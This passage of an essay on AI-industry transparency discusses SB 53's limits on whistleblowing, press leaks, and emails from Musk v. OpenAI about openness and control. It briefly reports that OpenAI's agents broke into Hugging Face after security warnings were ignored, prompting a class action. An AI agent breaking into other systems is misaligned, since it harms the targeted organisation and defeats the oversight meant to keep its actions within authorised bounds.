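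There are good reasons to limit who may receive a report. Officials can keep trade secrets and dangerous details confidential, and an employee who sends a memo to a newspaper may misjudge what is safe to reveal. But an attorney general's job is to decide whether a company has broken the law, and the office has no special expertise in whether rivals would follow a pause. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI companies asked for a way to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation as well as with boards and regulators. SB 53 did not create that channel. An independent expert organisation could hear objections to a lawful strategy without making them public.

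Some reasoning reaches the press anyway. On the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times described internal emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing. According to Duball's summary, executives had also ignored security concerns that staff raised months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Readers learned of this within months. If an employee sent the emails to the newspaper, SB 53 probably did not protect that person.

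### The emails in Musk v. OpenAI

Lawsuits can also reveal private reasoning, usually much later. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission, which it denies. Emails released during the dispute show the founders discussing how to handle advanced AI.

One exchange dates from January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI announced that it would encourage its researchers to publish their work. Scott Alexander had responded to the launch with an essay arguing that openness could be dangerous. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and progress comes suddenly, shared research helps whoever is least careful. Someone whose name OpenAI later redacted sent Musk the essay and asked for counterarguments, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues.

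Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, largely accepted the point and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

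OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, more than eight years later. Outsiders learned that its openness had been partly a recruiting tool, and that its leaders had expected almost from the start to give it up. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had cited safety and security as reasons to publish less, without mentioning recruitment. The information would have been useful to researchers who joined in 2016 because they believed in open science.

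The exchange also shows that outside criticism can work, since Alexander's public blog essay reached the founders and apparently affected what they wrote. But he couldn't respond to their answer. He or someone else might have asked who would supervise an organisation that kept its science secret, and when the change would begin. OpenAI could have published Sutskever's reasoning without revealing any algorithms, though that might have made hiring harder.

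In September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise more money. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to Musk and Sam Altman that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over advanced AI. They pointed out that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and questioned whether advanced AI was really his main motivation. Musk ended the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying.

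This exchange became public in a court filing in November 2024. By then, OpenAI had created a for-profit arm under Altman in 2019, and its board had dismissed him in 2023 and taken him back within days. If outside experts had known in 2018 how worried the founders were about one person gaining control, they could have examined the new structure for that danger. They might have asked whether the nonprofit board could really remove a chief executive whom staff and investors supported.

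It is hard to say whether the question would have changed anything. OpenAI needed far more money than donors were offering, and its leaders might have accepted a weak board to get it. Private criticism did have some effect, since the founders' own objections had already helped to stop one plan. Outsiders had the best chance to help during the 18 months between the 2017 emails and the creation of the for-profit arm, but the emails came out more than five years after that period ended.

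The emails survived because the people involved kept them. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted documents for five years. If OpenAI had deleted its messages after that long, both exchanges would have been gone before Musk sued.

### How lawsuits select documents

Each side in a lawsuit looks for documents that help it win. OpenAI released the 2016 exchange to show that Musk had agreed to less openness, and Musk's lawyers filed emails to show that the founders had promised him a nonprofit. Neither side had much reason to publish a long, balanced memo in which the founders weighed several strategies and changed their minds, if they ever wrote one.

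Each side can correct some of the other's selective quotation by releasing the rest of a conversation, and OpenAI has done this more than once. But both may prefer to leave out the same document, such as one that makes all the founders look careless. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets sealed, and legal privilege usually protects confidential advice from a company's lawyers. Discussions that took place only by phone leave nothing to release, and executives who have seen their rivals' emails in court may start making more of their decisions by phone.

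A lawsuit also needs someone with a legal claim. Musk could argue that OpenAI had misused his donations, but a member of the public generally can't sue a company over an unwise strategy. Duball reports that OpenAI also faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face. That case could bring out records of how the company tested its agents, but a memo on whether to pause would probably appear only if one side thought it would help them win.
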